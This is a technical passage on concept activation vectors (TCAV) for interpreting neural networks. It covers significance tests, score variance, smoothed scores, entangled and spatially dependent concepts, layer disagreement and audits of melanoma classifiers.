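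A high relative score doesn't show that the concept raises the logit compared with ordinary pictures. With the difference of means, the relative direction is

$$\bar a_{\text{stripes}} - \bar a_{\text{dots}} = (\bar a_{\text{stripes}} - \bar a_r) - (\bar a_{\text{dots}} - \bar a_r) ,$$

where $\bar a_r$ is the mean activation of random pictures. If the slope for an input is $-1$ along the stripes vector and $-3$ along the dots vector, both before scaling, then the relative slope is $-1 - (-3) = 2$. Stripes lower the logit here, but less than dots do. Kim and colleagues used relative CAVs in many of their experiments, usually with several other concepts together as the references. Their scores for stripes therefore compare stripes with other textures, and an analyst who wants to know whether stripes help at all also needs an ordinary CAV.

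### The original significance test

A set of unrelated pictures yields a CAV too, and that CAV yields a score. To filter out such results, Kim and colleagues train many CAVs for the same concept, typically 500, each with a different batch of random reference examples. They compute a TCAV score from each CAV and apply a two-sided t-test to ask whether the average differs from 0.5. With $r$ runs, the test statistic is

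$$t = \frac{\bar T - 0.5}{\mathrm{sd}(T) / \sqrt{r}} ,$$

where $\bar T$ is the average score and $\mathrm{sd}(T)$ is the standard deviation of the scores. A large positive or negative $t$ leads the analyst to reject the hypothesis that the true average is 0.5.

Kim and colleagues also use a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of hypotheses. They set this number to two, which lowers a threshold of 0.05 to 0.025. An analyst who tests ten concepts in five layers runs 50 tests and would need a threshold of 0.001 for the same protection.

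In the TCAV study of the network GoogLeNet, the "dotted" concept had a high score for zebras in one layer. The statistical test removed the CAVs behind that score, and "striped" always ranked highest among the results that passed. This agrees with common sense, but nobody had independent evidence that the network ignored dots.

Rejecting 0.5 does not show that an effect is large. Suppose the scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.10. Whether the test rejects 0.5 then depends on the number of runs:

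| Runs | Standard error | $t$ | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.032 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| 30 | 0.018 | 1.1 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 2.0 | 0.05 |
| 500 | 0.004 | 4.5 | 0.00001 |

With 500 runs, the test rejects almost any average outside 0.49 to 0.51. The extra runs make the average more precise, but an average of 0.52 still means that the concept raises the logit for barely more than half of the class.

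A more serious problem is that every run uses the same concept examples. Suppose the "concept" consists of 50 random photographs, and each run draws 50 reference photographs from the same pool. Suppose also that the upper part of the network is linear with gradient $c$, and that the CAV is the difference of means. Before scaling, the sensitivity in each run is

$$c \cdot \bar a_c - c \cdot \bar a_r ,$$

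and only $\bar a_r$ changes between runs. By chance, the value of $c \cdot \bar a_c$ for the chosen photographs will lie somewhat above or below the pool's average. If it lies one standard error above, about 84% of the runs give a score of 1 and the others give 0. Over 500 runs, $t$ is about 21, even though the concept is meaningless.

A different choice of photographs could just as easily have given a different score. In this example, the long-run average score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the test usually rejects 0.5 unless that average lies between about 0.45 and 0.55. Roughly 90% of meaningless concepts would therefore pass. Passing shows that this set of examples tends to push the score in one direction when the references change, but not that another set of examples of the same concept would do so, or that the concept has more influence than an arbitrary set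 of pictures.

### Comparing a concept with chance

Later users have compared the scores with those of random CAVs. Nicolson and colleagues train 30 CAVs per concept, each with the same concept examples and a different random set. They obtain random CAVs by training classifiers to separate pairs of random sets. They then compare the two average scores using Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different variances, and a concept passes if the p-value is below 0.01. The average score for random CAVs is often close to 0.5.

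This replaces an assumed value with a measured one, but it still compares averages. In the example above, the meaningless concept would average 0.84 and the random CAVs 0.5, and with 30 scores in each group, the test would typically detect the difference. Yet about a third of random concept sets would average at least as far from 0.5 as the meaningless concept does.

Pfau and colleagues instead use a permutation test. They shuffle the labels that mark which images show which concept, train a CAV on the shuffled data, compute its score, and repeat 500 times. The p-value is the share of shuffled scores that are at least as far from 0.5 as the real one.

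They tried both approaches on pairs that seemed unrelated: textures for the class "great white shark" and colours for the class "apron", in five layers of GoogLeNet. TCAV with its t-test found a significant effect in every case. RCAV with the permutation test did so in 13% of cases for textures and 5% for colours, and in none after a Bonferroni correction. For the shark, they also varied the test and the sensitivity measure separately, without the correction:

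| Test | TCAV's sensitivity | RCAV's change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| t-test | 100% | 93% |
| Comparison with random directions | 80% | 40% |
| Permutation test | 60% | 13% |

Switching to a permutation test lowered the false positive rate with either measure, but TCAV's rate was still 60%. These rates are rough because they come from only 15 cases (three textures in each of five layers). Pfau and colleagues also had no proof that the network ignores texture in sharks or colour in aprons, so some of these "false positives" may be real effects.

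In late layers, the permutation test may be unable to detect any concept. If the part of the network above the layer is linear, every CAV scores 0 or 1, including those trained on shuffled labels. These scores are all equally far from 0.5, so the p-value is always 1. The test's low false positive rate should therefore be judged together with its ability to detect real effects, which Pfau and colleagues could not measure on ImageNet because they did not know the true effects there.

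### Why the score can stay unstable when the direction settles

Wenkmann and Garreau analysed how the results vary when the concept examples stay fixed and the number of reference examples, $N$, grows. They measure a CAV's variability by summing the variances of its entries across repeated draws. For the difference of means, this total is proportional to $1/N$, because the concept mean is constant and the mean of $N$ independent reference examples has a variance proportional to $1/N$. They proved that the variance falls at the same rate for logistic regression, provided that the reference examples surround the concept mean in the latent space, extreme activations are rare enough, and the fitted weights converge.

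An input's sensitivity is the dot product of a fixed gradient and the CAV, so its variance also falls as $1/N$. The TCAV score behaves differently because it uses only the sign. Suppose the sensitivity of one input has the true value $\mu$, and random error with standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$ and a normal distribution. The probability that the analyst obtains a positive value is

$$P(S > 0) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{N}\,\mu}{\sigma}\right) ,$$

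where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. With $\sigma = 1$, this gives:

| True sensitivity $\mu$ | $N = 40$ | $N = 160$ | $N = 400$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1$ | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| $0.01$ | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| $0$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The sign is nearly settled at $N = 400$ for the input with $\mu = 0.1$, but for the input with $\mu = 0$, both signs remain equally likely however many reference examples the analyst adds. Inputs like the second also tend to change sign together because they all depend on the same CAV, so their changes need not cancel within a class. Wenkmann and Garreau call these inputs borderline points and use them to explain why the variance of TCAV scores often stops falling.

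Few real inputs will have a true sensitivity of exactly zero and still change sign between runs. With $\mu = 0.01$, an input's sign eventually settles, but in this example it takes 40,000 reference examples to reach the 98%, compared with 400 for an input with $\mu = 0.1$. In practice, the plateau may therefore be a very slow decline.

Wenkmann and Garreau tested the theory on four kinds of data. The models and concepts were:

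| Data | Models | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Images | ResNet50 and several other image networks | striped, zigzagged, dotted |
| Tables | a small network that predicts whether a person earns over $50,000 | male, female |
| Text | a BERT classifier of film reviews and the language model SmolLM2 | positive, negative and neutral adjectives |
| Images with text | CLIP and LLaVA-1.5 | striped, zigzagged, dotted |

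CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a caption, has no zebra logit, so they used the similarity between each zebra picture and the words "a photo of a zebra". They varied $N$ from 10 to 300 and computed 50 CAVs at each value, drawing the references from pools of 1,000 to 50,000 examples. They repeated the procedure ten times.

CAV variance fell roughly as $1/N$ for all four kinds of data. In further tests on the tabular data, changing the layer, activation scaling, strength of the penalty on large weights or training algorithm affected the amount of variance but not the general trend. Changing the classifier's random starting point made little difference.

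For ResNet50, they fitted curves of the form $a/N + b$ to the variances, where $b$ is the variance that would remain with unlimited reference examples. Comparing $b$ with the fitted variance at $N = 10$ shows how much of the initial variance would never disappear. In one middle layer, the shares are:

| Estimator | Share of CAV variance that remains | Share of TCAV score variance that remains |
|---|---|---|
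| SVM | 62% | 65% |
| Logistic regression | 11% | 25% |
| Difference of means | 1% | 7% |

For logistic regression and the difference of means, the score keeps a larger share of its variance than the CAV does, as expected if borderline inputs contribute to the variation. But the score's variance also levels off at a much higher value for estimators whose CAVs do not fully settle, so borderline inputs are only part of the cause. Switching to the difference of means removes much of this remaining variance. The score then has a variance of 0.00033, or a standard deviation of about 0.02. These limits are estimates extrapolated beyond 300 reference examples.

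The $1/N$ rule also leaves out the choice of concept examples. If these are a random sample too, then the covariance matrix of the difference-of-means CAV is

$$C = \frac{\Sigma_c}{n_c} + \frac{\Sigma_r}{n_r} ,$$

as Schnoor and colleagues show in *α-TCAV*. Here $n_c$ and $n_r$ are the numbers of concept and reference examples, and $\Sigma_c$ and $\Sigma_r$ are the covariance matrices of their activations. With 50 concept examples and equal spread in both sets, the variance is proportional to $1/50 + 1/n_r$. This is $0.040$ for 50 references and $0.023$ for 300, but it never falls below $0.020$. Beyond a few hundred references, collecting more concept examples helps much more. Wenkmann and Garreau likewise found that larger concept sets made CAVs more stable for all four kinds of data.

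### Averaging several runs

Multi-run TCAV reduces the variation by averaging the scores of several CAVs, each trained on a different sample of reference examples. If the $r$ scores are independent and each has variance $V$, their average has variance $V/r$. This works even when the individual scores have reached a plateau. In an experiment with images, Wenkmann and Garreau divided 2,000 reference examples into different numbers of equal batches and found that the variance of the average fell as the number of batches rose.

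They therefore recommend using the difference of means and putting all the reference examples into one CAV when an analyst needs a stable direction, for example to change a model's behaviour by moving its activations. For a stable TCAV score, they recommend training several CAVs on modest samples and averaging the results. In their experiments, doubling the number of runs multiplied the computing time by about 1.5.

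However, smaller batches make each CAV noisier, which pulls the average score towards 0.5. Suppose an input's true sensitivity is twice the standard deviation of its error when the analyst trains one CAV on all the examples. That CAV gives the correct sign with probability $\Phi(2)$, or 98%. Splitting the examples into five batches multiplies the standard deviation in each run by $\sqrt{5}$, so the probability falls to $\Phi(2/\sqrt{5})$, or 81%. Averaging the five runs makes the result more repeatable for borderline inputs but does not undo this shift.

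### Replacing the sign with a smooth function

Schnoor and colleagues argue that the abrupt change from 0 to 1 at a sensitivity of zero causes the instability. Their method, α-TCAV, replaces it with a smooth curve. Each input contributes $\Phi(\alpha S(x))$, which is close to 0 for strongly negative sensitivities, close to 1 for strongly positive ones, and 0.5 at zero. A very large $\alpha$ gives the ordinary TCAV score, while an $\alpha$ close to zero makes every input contribute about 0.5.

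The amount of smoothing should depend on how uncertain each sensitivity is. Using the CAV's covariance matrix $C$, Schnoor and colleagues calculate the standard deviation $\tau(x)$ of an input's sensitivity and average the smoothed signs over the class:

$$\tau(x)^2 = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot C \, \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)), \qquad \mathrm{TCAV}_\kappa = \frac{1}{|X_k|} \sum_{x \in X_k} \Phi\!\left(\kappa \, \frac{S(x)}{\tau(x)}\right) .$$

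The number $\kappa$ controls the steepness of the curve, so $\alpha = \kappa/\tau(x)$ for each input. For the difference of means, an analyst need not store the whole matrix $C$, which would be enormous in a large layer. The analyst can instead take the dot product of the gradient with each example's activations and calculate the variance of these products within the concept set and within the reference set.

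Schnoor and colleagues single out two values of $\kappa$. With $\kappa = 1$, written $\alpha^\dagger$ in their paper, an input's contribution is the probability that its true sensitivity is positive, assuming normally distributed errors and no prior expectation about the sensitivity. The class score is then the expected share of inputs with a positive sensitivity. With $\kappa = 1/\sqrt{r-1}$, written $\alpha^*$, the score has the same expected value as the average of $r$ runs on equal batches, but needs only one CAV.

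In the four-input example, suppose each entry of the CAV has an independent error with a standard deviation of $0.5$. Then $\tau(x)$ is half the length of the input's gradient. Matching five runs requires $\kappa = 1/2$, and the contributions are:

| $S(x)$ | $\tau(x)$ | Ordinary TCAV | $\kappa = 1$ | $\kappa = 1/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.4$ | $0.71$ | 1 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| $0.6$ | $0.50$ | 1 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
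| $1.2$ | $1.00$ | 1 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| $-0.8$ | $0.50$ | 0 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| **Score** | | **0.75** | **0.70** | **0.63** |

The inputs with sensitivities of $0.6$ and $1.2$ contribute equally, because the larger sensitivity is also twice as uncertain. The smooth score therefore measures how certain the sign of the concept's effect is, not how strong the effect is. As the analyst adds more examples of both kinds, $\tau(x)$ shrinks and the score with $\kappa = 1$ approaches the ordinary count, which ignores magnitude.

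The same formulas allow a direct comparison of the methods for a single input. The table gives the expected contribution, with its standard deviation in brackets, when the total number of examples is the same for every method:

| Method | True sensitivity is zero | True sensitivity is $2\tau$ |
|---|---|---|
| One CAV, ordinary TCAV | 0.50 (0.50) | 0.98 (0.15) |
| Average of five runs | 0.50 (0.22) | 0.81 (0.17) |
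| α-TCAV, $\kappa = 1/2$ | 0.50 (0.18) | 0.81 (0.12) |
| α-TCAV, $\kappa = 1$ | 0.50 (0.29) | 0.92 (0.13) |

Averaging five runs helps greatly when the true sensitivity is zero. When the sensitivity is clearly positive, averaging is slightly less stable than using one CAV and much further from the correct value of 1. With $\kappa = 1/2$, α-TCAV has the same expected value as the five-run average and varies less in both cases. Schnoor and colleagues proved that, for whole classes too, the matched score never has a larger variance than the multi-run average if the errors are normal and the analyst knows $C$. The guarantee is weaker if the analyst has to estimate $C$.

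### The test on bird photographs

To check these predictions, Schnoor and colleagues used bird photographs labelled by species and visible attributes. They kept a pretrained ResNet18 fixed and trained a nonlinear classifier on its activations, repeating this with three random seeds. They tested ten attributes in ten bird classes, using 40, 160 or 400 examples in total. For each setting, they drew 250 samples and applied every method to the same samples. Multi-run TCAV divided each sample into five batches.

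The results largely followed the theory. The score with $\alpha^*$ stayed close to the multi-run average and had the lowest variance of the four methods, while ordinary TCAV from one CAV had the highest. The smooth scores ranked the concepts in almost the same order as the unsmoothed scores, so an analyst who only wants to know which of several well-separated concepts matters most would gain little from smoothing.

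The researchers measured accuracy against a more precise reference direction, which they estimated from separate data. They used the Brier score, the mean squared difference between each input's contribution and the sign of its sensitivity along the reference direction, coded as 0 or 1. $\alpha^\dagger$ performed best overall when the reference came from all the photographs pooled together. The researchers also built a reference by comparing birds with and without the attribute within each species, which reduces the influence of species that often have it. Against this reference, the more conservative $\alpha^*$ was generally more accurate.

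The Brier comparison included only inputs whose reference sign was clear, so it left out many of the borderline cases that motivated the method. It also measured agreement with another CAV rather than the network's response to a real change in a bird's attribute. For some smoothed scores, the error in the class score, measured against the within-species reference, rose slightly as the budget grew. The CAV was converging on a direction that partly reflected species, and neither smoothing nor more examples could correct that.

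### One CAV or several

Schnoor and colleagues advise analysts to fit one CAV on all the available examples, while Wenkmann and Garreau advise averaging several runs, because they have different aims. Wenkmann and Garreau minimise the variation of a score that counts signs, and averaging does this effectively when many inputs are borderline. Schnoor and colleagues first minimise the error in the direction, then use the direction's estimated uncertainty to avoid treating doubtful signs as certain.

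If an analyst can estimate $\tau(x)$ reliably, one CAV with a smooth score is the better choice. It avoids the extra noise of small batches, and with $\kappa = 1$ the score can be read as an expected share of the class. However, the evidence for its practical advantage comes from only one collection of photographs and one network design. With the ordinary sign count, it is still sensible to do several runs to see how much the score depends on the references. It helps to report the spread of the scores as well as their average, because an average of 0.6 could come from runs that all score close to 0.6, or from a late layer where 60% of the runs score 1 and the rest score 0.

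## What else a concept direction can pick up

A CAV can be stable and still represent something other than its label. For example, pictures of cars usually also show roads. Collecting more of these pictures makes the direction more stable, but it may still represent cars and roads together. Averaging several runs or smoothing the score does not correct this.

### High accuracy without the concept

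Analysts usually judge a CAV by how accurately its classifier sorts held-out images. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested whether high accuracy shows that the direction matches its intended concept, a property they call concept alignment. They used 148 kinds of object from Broden and one late layer of ResNet50. For the horse concept, for example, they first trained an ordinary classifier on 50 pictures with horses and 50 without. They ran it on more pictures without horses until it had mislabelled 50 as horses. They then trained a second classifier to separate these 50 false positives from ordinary pictures without horses, so its training set contained no horses.

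On held-out pictures, half of which showed the object, the ordinary classifiers were right 81% of the time on average and the second classifiers 74%. The two CAVs for an object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the CAVs for "sink" and "toilet".

The procedure produces part of this similarity, since the first classifier selects the pictures for the second. Some false positives may also show cows or donkeys, which share real features with horses. But these two effects do not easily account for the 74%. A classifier can detect an object fairly well from whatever tends to accompany or resemble it, so an accuracy of 80% is weak evidence that a CAV represents the object itself.

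Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues measured how much the CAVs depended on the surroundings by replacing the backgrounds of the test pictures with random ones. They also traced each classifier's output back to positions in the picture and calculated how much of the positive evidence lay on the object. One of the estimators they compared fits the direction so that the evidence falls inside an outline of the object.

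| Estimator | Accuracy | Accuracy with random backgrounds | Positive evidence on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
| Difference of means | 80.4% | 53.5% | 14.3% |
| Fitted to outlines | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% |

Pasted backgrounds look unnatural, which may explain some of the drop in accuracy, but the estimator fitted to outlines lost only about four percentage points on the same kind of pictures. The last column is mainly useful for comparing estimators, because if evidence were spread evenly over a picture, the score would equal the object's share of the area, which is small for many objects.

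A further measure compares the activations before and after a change that leaves the concept in place, such as a new background. If $\Delta$ is the change in activations, the robustness of a CAV is

$$R = 1 - \text{average of } \frac{|v \cdot \Delta|}{\lVert \Delta \rVert} .$$

For new backgrounds, logistic regression scored 0.938, lower than the score of about 0.997 that a random direction would get in a layer with 100,352 activations. The CAV therefore responded to the background about 25 times as strongly as a random direction would.

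These results limit the case for the difference of means, because ordinary photographs with and without a concept often differ in other ways. Adding more pictures does not help much. If 99 of 100 car pictures show a road, the one exception hardly moves the mean, whereas a classifier can adjust its boundary to fit it. In these experiments, the difference of means worked well with few examples but stopped improving as the researchers added more, while logistic regression kept improving.

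An analyst can also check a CAV against classes for which the right answer is obvious. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues computed scores for "dog" in all 1,000 ImageNet classes, including more than a hundred dog breeds. Unlike ordinary TCAV, they used the slope of the predicted probability instead of the logit, and measured it at pictures of dogs instead of pictures from each class. Moving towards "dog" raised the output about 70% of the time for the breeds and close to 50% of the time for most other classes. This held for every estimator, so even the imperfect CAVs captured something specific to dogs. In several late layers, however, the breeds did not stand out from other classes. Since classifiers tend to become more accurate in later layers, an analyst who picked the layer by accuracy could easily have chosen one of these.

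### How the example dataset changes the direction

A concept's CAV can depend on the image collection used to compute it. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) computed CAVs for 32 concepts in a ResNet18 scene classifier, once from ADE20k and once from Pascal, two of the collections that make up Broden. Both sets of CAVs separated pictures with the concept from pictures without it, with an average area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 92% for ADE20k and 88% for Pascal. AUC is the probability that a picture with the concept receives a higher score than one without it. Yet the two CAVs for a concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08. The similarity was 0.27 for "ceiling" and slightly negative for "rock".

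The researchers suspected that the collections differ too much in content. For example, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's pictures and 0.5% of ADE20k's. Part of the gap may be sampling noise, since two samples from a single collection would also give different CAVs. Two very different directions can also have slopes of the same sign, so the TCAV scores may differ less than the CAVs do. But a similarity this low means the label "rock" does not identify one direction in this network.

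Ramaswamy and colleagues found similar differences with a simpler method, which predicts the model's output from the concepts people have labelled in each picture. "Dog" was among the most important concepts for cornfields when they used Pascal, but not when they used ADE20k. They advise analysts to choose examples that resemble the model's training data, though they admit this is difficult because few large collections have concept labels.

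They also recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class they explain. If a network recognises bathrooms better than toilets, it probably does not identify bathrooms by first finding a toilet. The median accuracy, adjusted for how common each label is, was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. The comparison favours the classes, though, because the scene network was trained on them directly, while a linear classifier had to read the concepts from another network's features.

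Somebody could also exploit this dependence to manipulate the score. In *Concept Activation Vectors*, Schnoor and colleagues point out that the choice of reference examples is rather arbitrary, and show that an adversary can use it to push TCAV scores towards 0 or 1. They present this as a worst case, in a small image classifier. Manipulation matters most when whoever computes the score has an interest in the result, as when a company audits its own model. An auditor can make this harder by fixing the reference set in advance, publishing it and repeating the test with references that somebody else has chosen.

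### Concepts that occur together

Nicolson and colleagues say that a CAV for one concept is entangled with a second if it also separates pictures that show the second concept from pictures that don't. Formally, the dot product $v \cdot f_l(x)$ must be larger for every picture with the second concept than for any picture without it. A TCAV score for the first concept then includes the effect of the second.

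To study this with known answers, they created Elements, a synthetic dataset in which each image contains four objects, each with a colour, a shape and a texture. The classes are combinations of these properties, such as "striped triangles". They trained small convolutional networks on three versions of the dataset. In the first, all combinations of colour, shape and texture were equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red, but they could also be other colours. In the third, every triangle was red and every red object was a triangle. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity in the first network and slight positive similarity in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept.

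For the class "striped triangles", the first network had high TCAV scores for stripes and triangles only. The second also had a high score for red, even though the class is not defined by colour.

This is partly because the four red objects in each example of "red" are all triangles in the second version. Suppose one neuron's activation, $a_1$, is the share of objects that are triangles, and another's, $a_2$, is the share that are red. The red examples then have activations $(1, 1)$. If the random references average $(0.4, 0.2)$, the "red" CAV, taken as the difference of means, is $(0.6, 0.8)$. Suppose the logit is $5a_1$, which depends only on triangles. Its slope along the CAV is still $5 \times 0.6 = 3$ for every input, so the TCAV score for red is 1.

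The analyst could solve the problem here by using triangles of other colours as references. Their activations are $(1, 0)$, so the difference of means would be $(0, 1)$ and the slope would be zero. This is impossible in the third version of Elements, which has no triangles of other colours.

Nicolson and colleagues considered the high score for red misleading. Of the 5,000 test images, 2,374 contained striped triangles, and the network classified all of them correctly, so they thought the network was unlikely to be using colour. But this accuracy doesn't rule out the use of colour. In the second version, a striped red object is always a striped triangle, so a network could treat red as extra evidence without making mistakes. Changing the colour of objects and measuring the logit would settle whether the network uses colour.

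The CAVs for red, green and blue had negative similarities to one another. Pictures full of red objects contain no green or blue ones, so the CAV for "red" also represents "not green" and "not blue". On ImageNet, the CAV for "sidewalk" was most similar to those for "bicycle", "road" and "hedge". Many of the hedge examples also showed a path or road. Nicolson and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the CAVs of related concepts before interpreting any score. The similarities also show which concepts are associated in the examples and the network.

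CAVs can also be fitted so that their directions are less similar. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) fit many CAVs at once and add a penalty on the squared cosine similarity of each pair. They tested this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces in which beards and neckties often occur together, and on cartoon birds whose beaks and tails they had deliberately correlated. The CAVs became almost perpendicular and still separated pictures with and without each concept nearly as well as before.

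Perpendicular CAVs can still be wrong. In the example above, suppose the CAV for "triangle" is $(1, 0)$, which is correct, and the CAV for "red" is $(0.6, 0.8)$, which is wrong. Removing the triangle part from "red" gives $(0, 1)$, the correct direction. But removing the red part from "triangle" gives $(0.8, -0.6)$, which makes the two CAVs perpendicular but leaves both wrong. The separation test cannot reliably distinguish these outcomes if its pictures contain the same correlation. Erogullari and colleagues warn that too strong a penalty probably yields arbitrary perpendicular directions.

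### Where in the picture the concept appears

Flattening a convolutional layer's output gives the CAV separate weights for each position in the layer's grid. If all the striped examples have their stripes on the left, the CAV will represent stripes on the left. Nicolson and colleagues call such a CAV spatially dependent.

They detect this by reshaping the CAV back into the layer's grid and calculating the length of the weight vector at each position, which they call the spatial norm. Suppose a layer has two positions with two channels each, and the CAV is $(0.6, 0.8)$ on the left and $(0, 0)$ on the right. The spatial norms are 1 and 0, and the gradient on the right adds nothing to the conceptual sensitivity, whatever its value.

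When the researchers averaged 30 CAVs trained on ordinary examples of stripes, the spatial norms were even across the picture. Individual CAVs had uneven patterns that changed with the reference examples. Averaging several runs cancels out these accidental patterns, but if the concept examples favour one position, that pattern remains.

Nicolson and colleagues use this property to test a model. They trained a network on a version of Elements with classes such as "striped triangles on the left", and made separate CAVs for stripes and triangles on the left and on the right. For that class, the left-hand CAVs had high TCAV scores, while the right-hand ones often did not differ significantly from random CAVs. The network's response to these concepts therefore depended on their position. A vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, showed a weaker form of the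 same pattern.

If position should not matter, an analyst can sum each channel over all positions before fitting the CAV, so that the channel has a single weight. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that this pooling raised the accuracy of logistic regression from 82.9% to 84.8%, and from 55.1% to 57.1% with random backgrounds. Without pooling, the CAVs for "building" often gave weight to the upper corners of the picture, perhaps because sky there indicates an outdoor scene. Pooling reduced this effect but did not eliminate it. The researchers suspect that the network can detect the edge of an image from the blank padding that convolutional layers add around it, which would let a channel carry information about position even after pooling.

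### Different answers from different layers

A CAV belongs to one layer, and the CAV for the same concept in another layer may have a different effect on the network. Let $g$ be the part of the network between two layers, and let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be the CAVs in the earlier and the later one. Nicolson and colleagues call them consistent if, for the activations $a$ of every input,

$$g(a + v_1) = g(a) + v_2 .$$

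The ReLU, a common step in neural networks that replaces negative numbers with zero, breaks this condition. Adding 1 to an activation of 2 raises the ReLU's output by 1, but adding 1 to $-0.5$ raises it by only $0.5$, and adding 1 to $-3$ has no effect. No single $v_2$ matches all three changes. Nicolson and colleagues proved that consistent vectors exist only if $g$ is a linear function plus a function that repeats with every step of $v_1$, an unlikely form for a trained network.

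In ResNet50, the CAVs for stripes in different layers were related but not equivalent. Even a later-layer vector optimised to match the earlier CAV left some error. The later layer's ordinary CAV left more error than this, but less than random CAVs did. Artificial images that strongly activate the "car" CAVs suggest why the layers differ. The images show box-like shapes for earlier layers and recognisable sections of cars for later ones.

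TCAV needs much less than exact consistency, because it uses only the sign of each slope. In practice, though, its scores for different layers can contradict each other. In Elements, "cross" appeared to raise the logit for "solid red squares" in one layer and lower it in the next, although the classifiers were more than 93% accurate in both. In ResNet50, "striped" had a positive influence on tigers and leopards in a late layer but no clear influence in earlier ones, although accuracy was above 96% in all of these layers.

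To find out how often layers disagree, Nicolson and colleagues took each pair of concept and class and counted the layers whose TCAV score was above the average for random CAVs. If $p$ is the share of such layers, the layer consistency score is $|2p - 1|$, which is 1 if all layers fall on the same side of the average and 0 if they split evenly. The mean was 0.84 for 690 pairs in Elements and 0.87 for 96 pairs in ImageNet. Even splits were rare, but 158 of the Elements pairs and 13 of the ImageNet pairs scored below 0.5. With eight layers, a score below 0.5 means that at least three disagree with the rest. The researchers recommend testing several layers and treating disagreement as a reason not to draw a conclusion.

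Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026), in *E-TCAV*, propose computing the TCAV score only in the penultimate layer and using that score for the few layers just before it too. Only a linear step follows the penultimate layer, so one dot product replaces all the gradients. This saved 12% to 32% of the computing time in their tests. The shortcut works only if those earlier layers would have given similar scores. They measure this with an agreement score, which is 1 minus the average absolute difference between two layers' TCAV scores.

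In three image networks and one text network, agreement was mostly above 0.75 up to four layers before the penultimate one, but there were large exceptions. The results for ResNet50 on skin lesions and on ImageNet were:

| Layers before the penultimate | Skin lesions, difference of means | Skin lesions, SVM | ImageNet, difference of means | ImageNet, SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.762 | 1.000 | 0.950 |
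| 2 | 0.998 | 0.735 | 0.662 | 0.932 |
| 3 | 0.989 | 0.756 | 0.631 | 0.795 |
| 4 | 0.903 | 0.678 | 0.352 | 0.540 |
| 5 | 0.885 | 0.708 | 0.244 | 0.443 |

Agreement of 0.244 is very poor, because if the penultimate score is always 0 or 1, a layer that scored 0.5 for every concept would still reach 0.5. Agreement could also be poor close to the end of the network. In DenseNet121, a network with many short connections between layers, agreement on CelebA was 0.200 in the layer closest to the penultimate one and 0.999 in the layer before that.

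Aslam and colleagues recommend the difference of means in general and an SVM for complex data such as ImageNet. Their ImageNet test covered only stripes in a few animal classes, so it is weak evidence for a general rule. An analyst with a new model cannot know whether the shortcut is safe without computing some of the scores it is meant to replace. Agreement between layers also doesn't show that the label is right, since a CAV that picks up both cars and roads could give the same score in every layer.

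The same objection applies to a method that merges the CAVs of many layers into one. *GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) compresses the CAVs to a common size, combines them, and converts the result back into a vector for each layer. The TCAV scores then vary much less between layers. But the training procedure directly penalises this variation, so the reduction is not evidence that the merged direction is closer to the concept.

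### The melanoma classifiers

Nicolson and colleagues applied their checks to a ResNet50 they had trained to recognise melanoma. The network reached an AUC of 0.91. They tested 12 concepts that dermatologists use, such as irregular streaks, and three features of the photographs that should not affect a diagnosis: rulers, dark corners and dark borders.

With random skin pictures as references, the classifiers for the medical concepts were only 50% to 65% accurate. When the researchers used pictures that experts had labelled as lacking the feature, accuracy rose to 60% to 75%. The classifiers for the photographic features were 80% to 90% accurate. The TCAV scores still looked plausible, because irregular features scored high for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect, and many scores agreed across layers.

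The similarities between the CAVs are a reason to doubt this result. Regular and irregular blood vessels are opposites, but with the "absent" references their CAVs had a similarity of 0.11, while the CAV for regular vessels had a zero or negative similarity to the CAV for every other concept. Nicolson and colleagues attributed this to the shared references. Suppose one neuron's activation depends on how irregular the vessels are and another's on how visible they are. Let pictures without vessels have activations $(0, 0)$, regular vessels $(-1, 2)$ and irregular vessels $(1, 2)$. Both CAVs then point mostly towards visible vessels, and their similarity is 0.6. If the regular and irregular sets served as references for each other, their CAVs would point in opposite directions.

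Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could give meaningful scores. For the CAVs with "absent" references, though, a positive similarity of 0.11 may mean that the label is incomplete rather than wrong, since a picture with irregular vessels does contain vessels. Even so, a high score would not show whether the network responds to irregularity or to any visible vessel.

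The photographic features had better CAVs, but their results were also unclear. The CAV for dark borders had its largest spatial norms at the top of the picture. Randomly flipping the examples improved its accuracy, but the pattern mostly remained. The ruler appeared to raise the melanoma logit in one layer and lower it in another, and the two classifiers' accuracies differed by less than one percentage point.

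The true influence of each concept on this network was unknown. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained 16 control classifiers, each with one known target, such as pigmentation. They paired training pictures that differed strongly in the target but hardly at all in six other concepts. TCAV identified the target in 11 of the 16 classifiers but failed for all four vision transformers and one ResNet50.

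An earlier control was designed less carefully. Its target was a blue-whitish veil, which is so rare in the data that the pictures with "high" and "low" values differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in the veil, compared with 1.22 in blood vessels. When the researchers generated pictures with more of each concept, adding vessels changed the classifier's logit about four times as much as adding the veil. TCAV still identified the veil as the target, because the concept examples came from the same labels and had the same imbalance.

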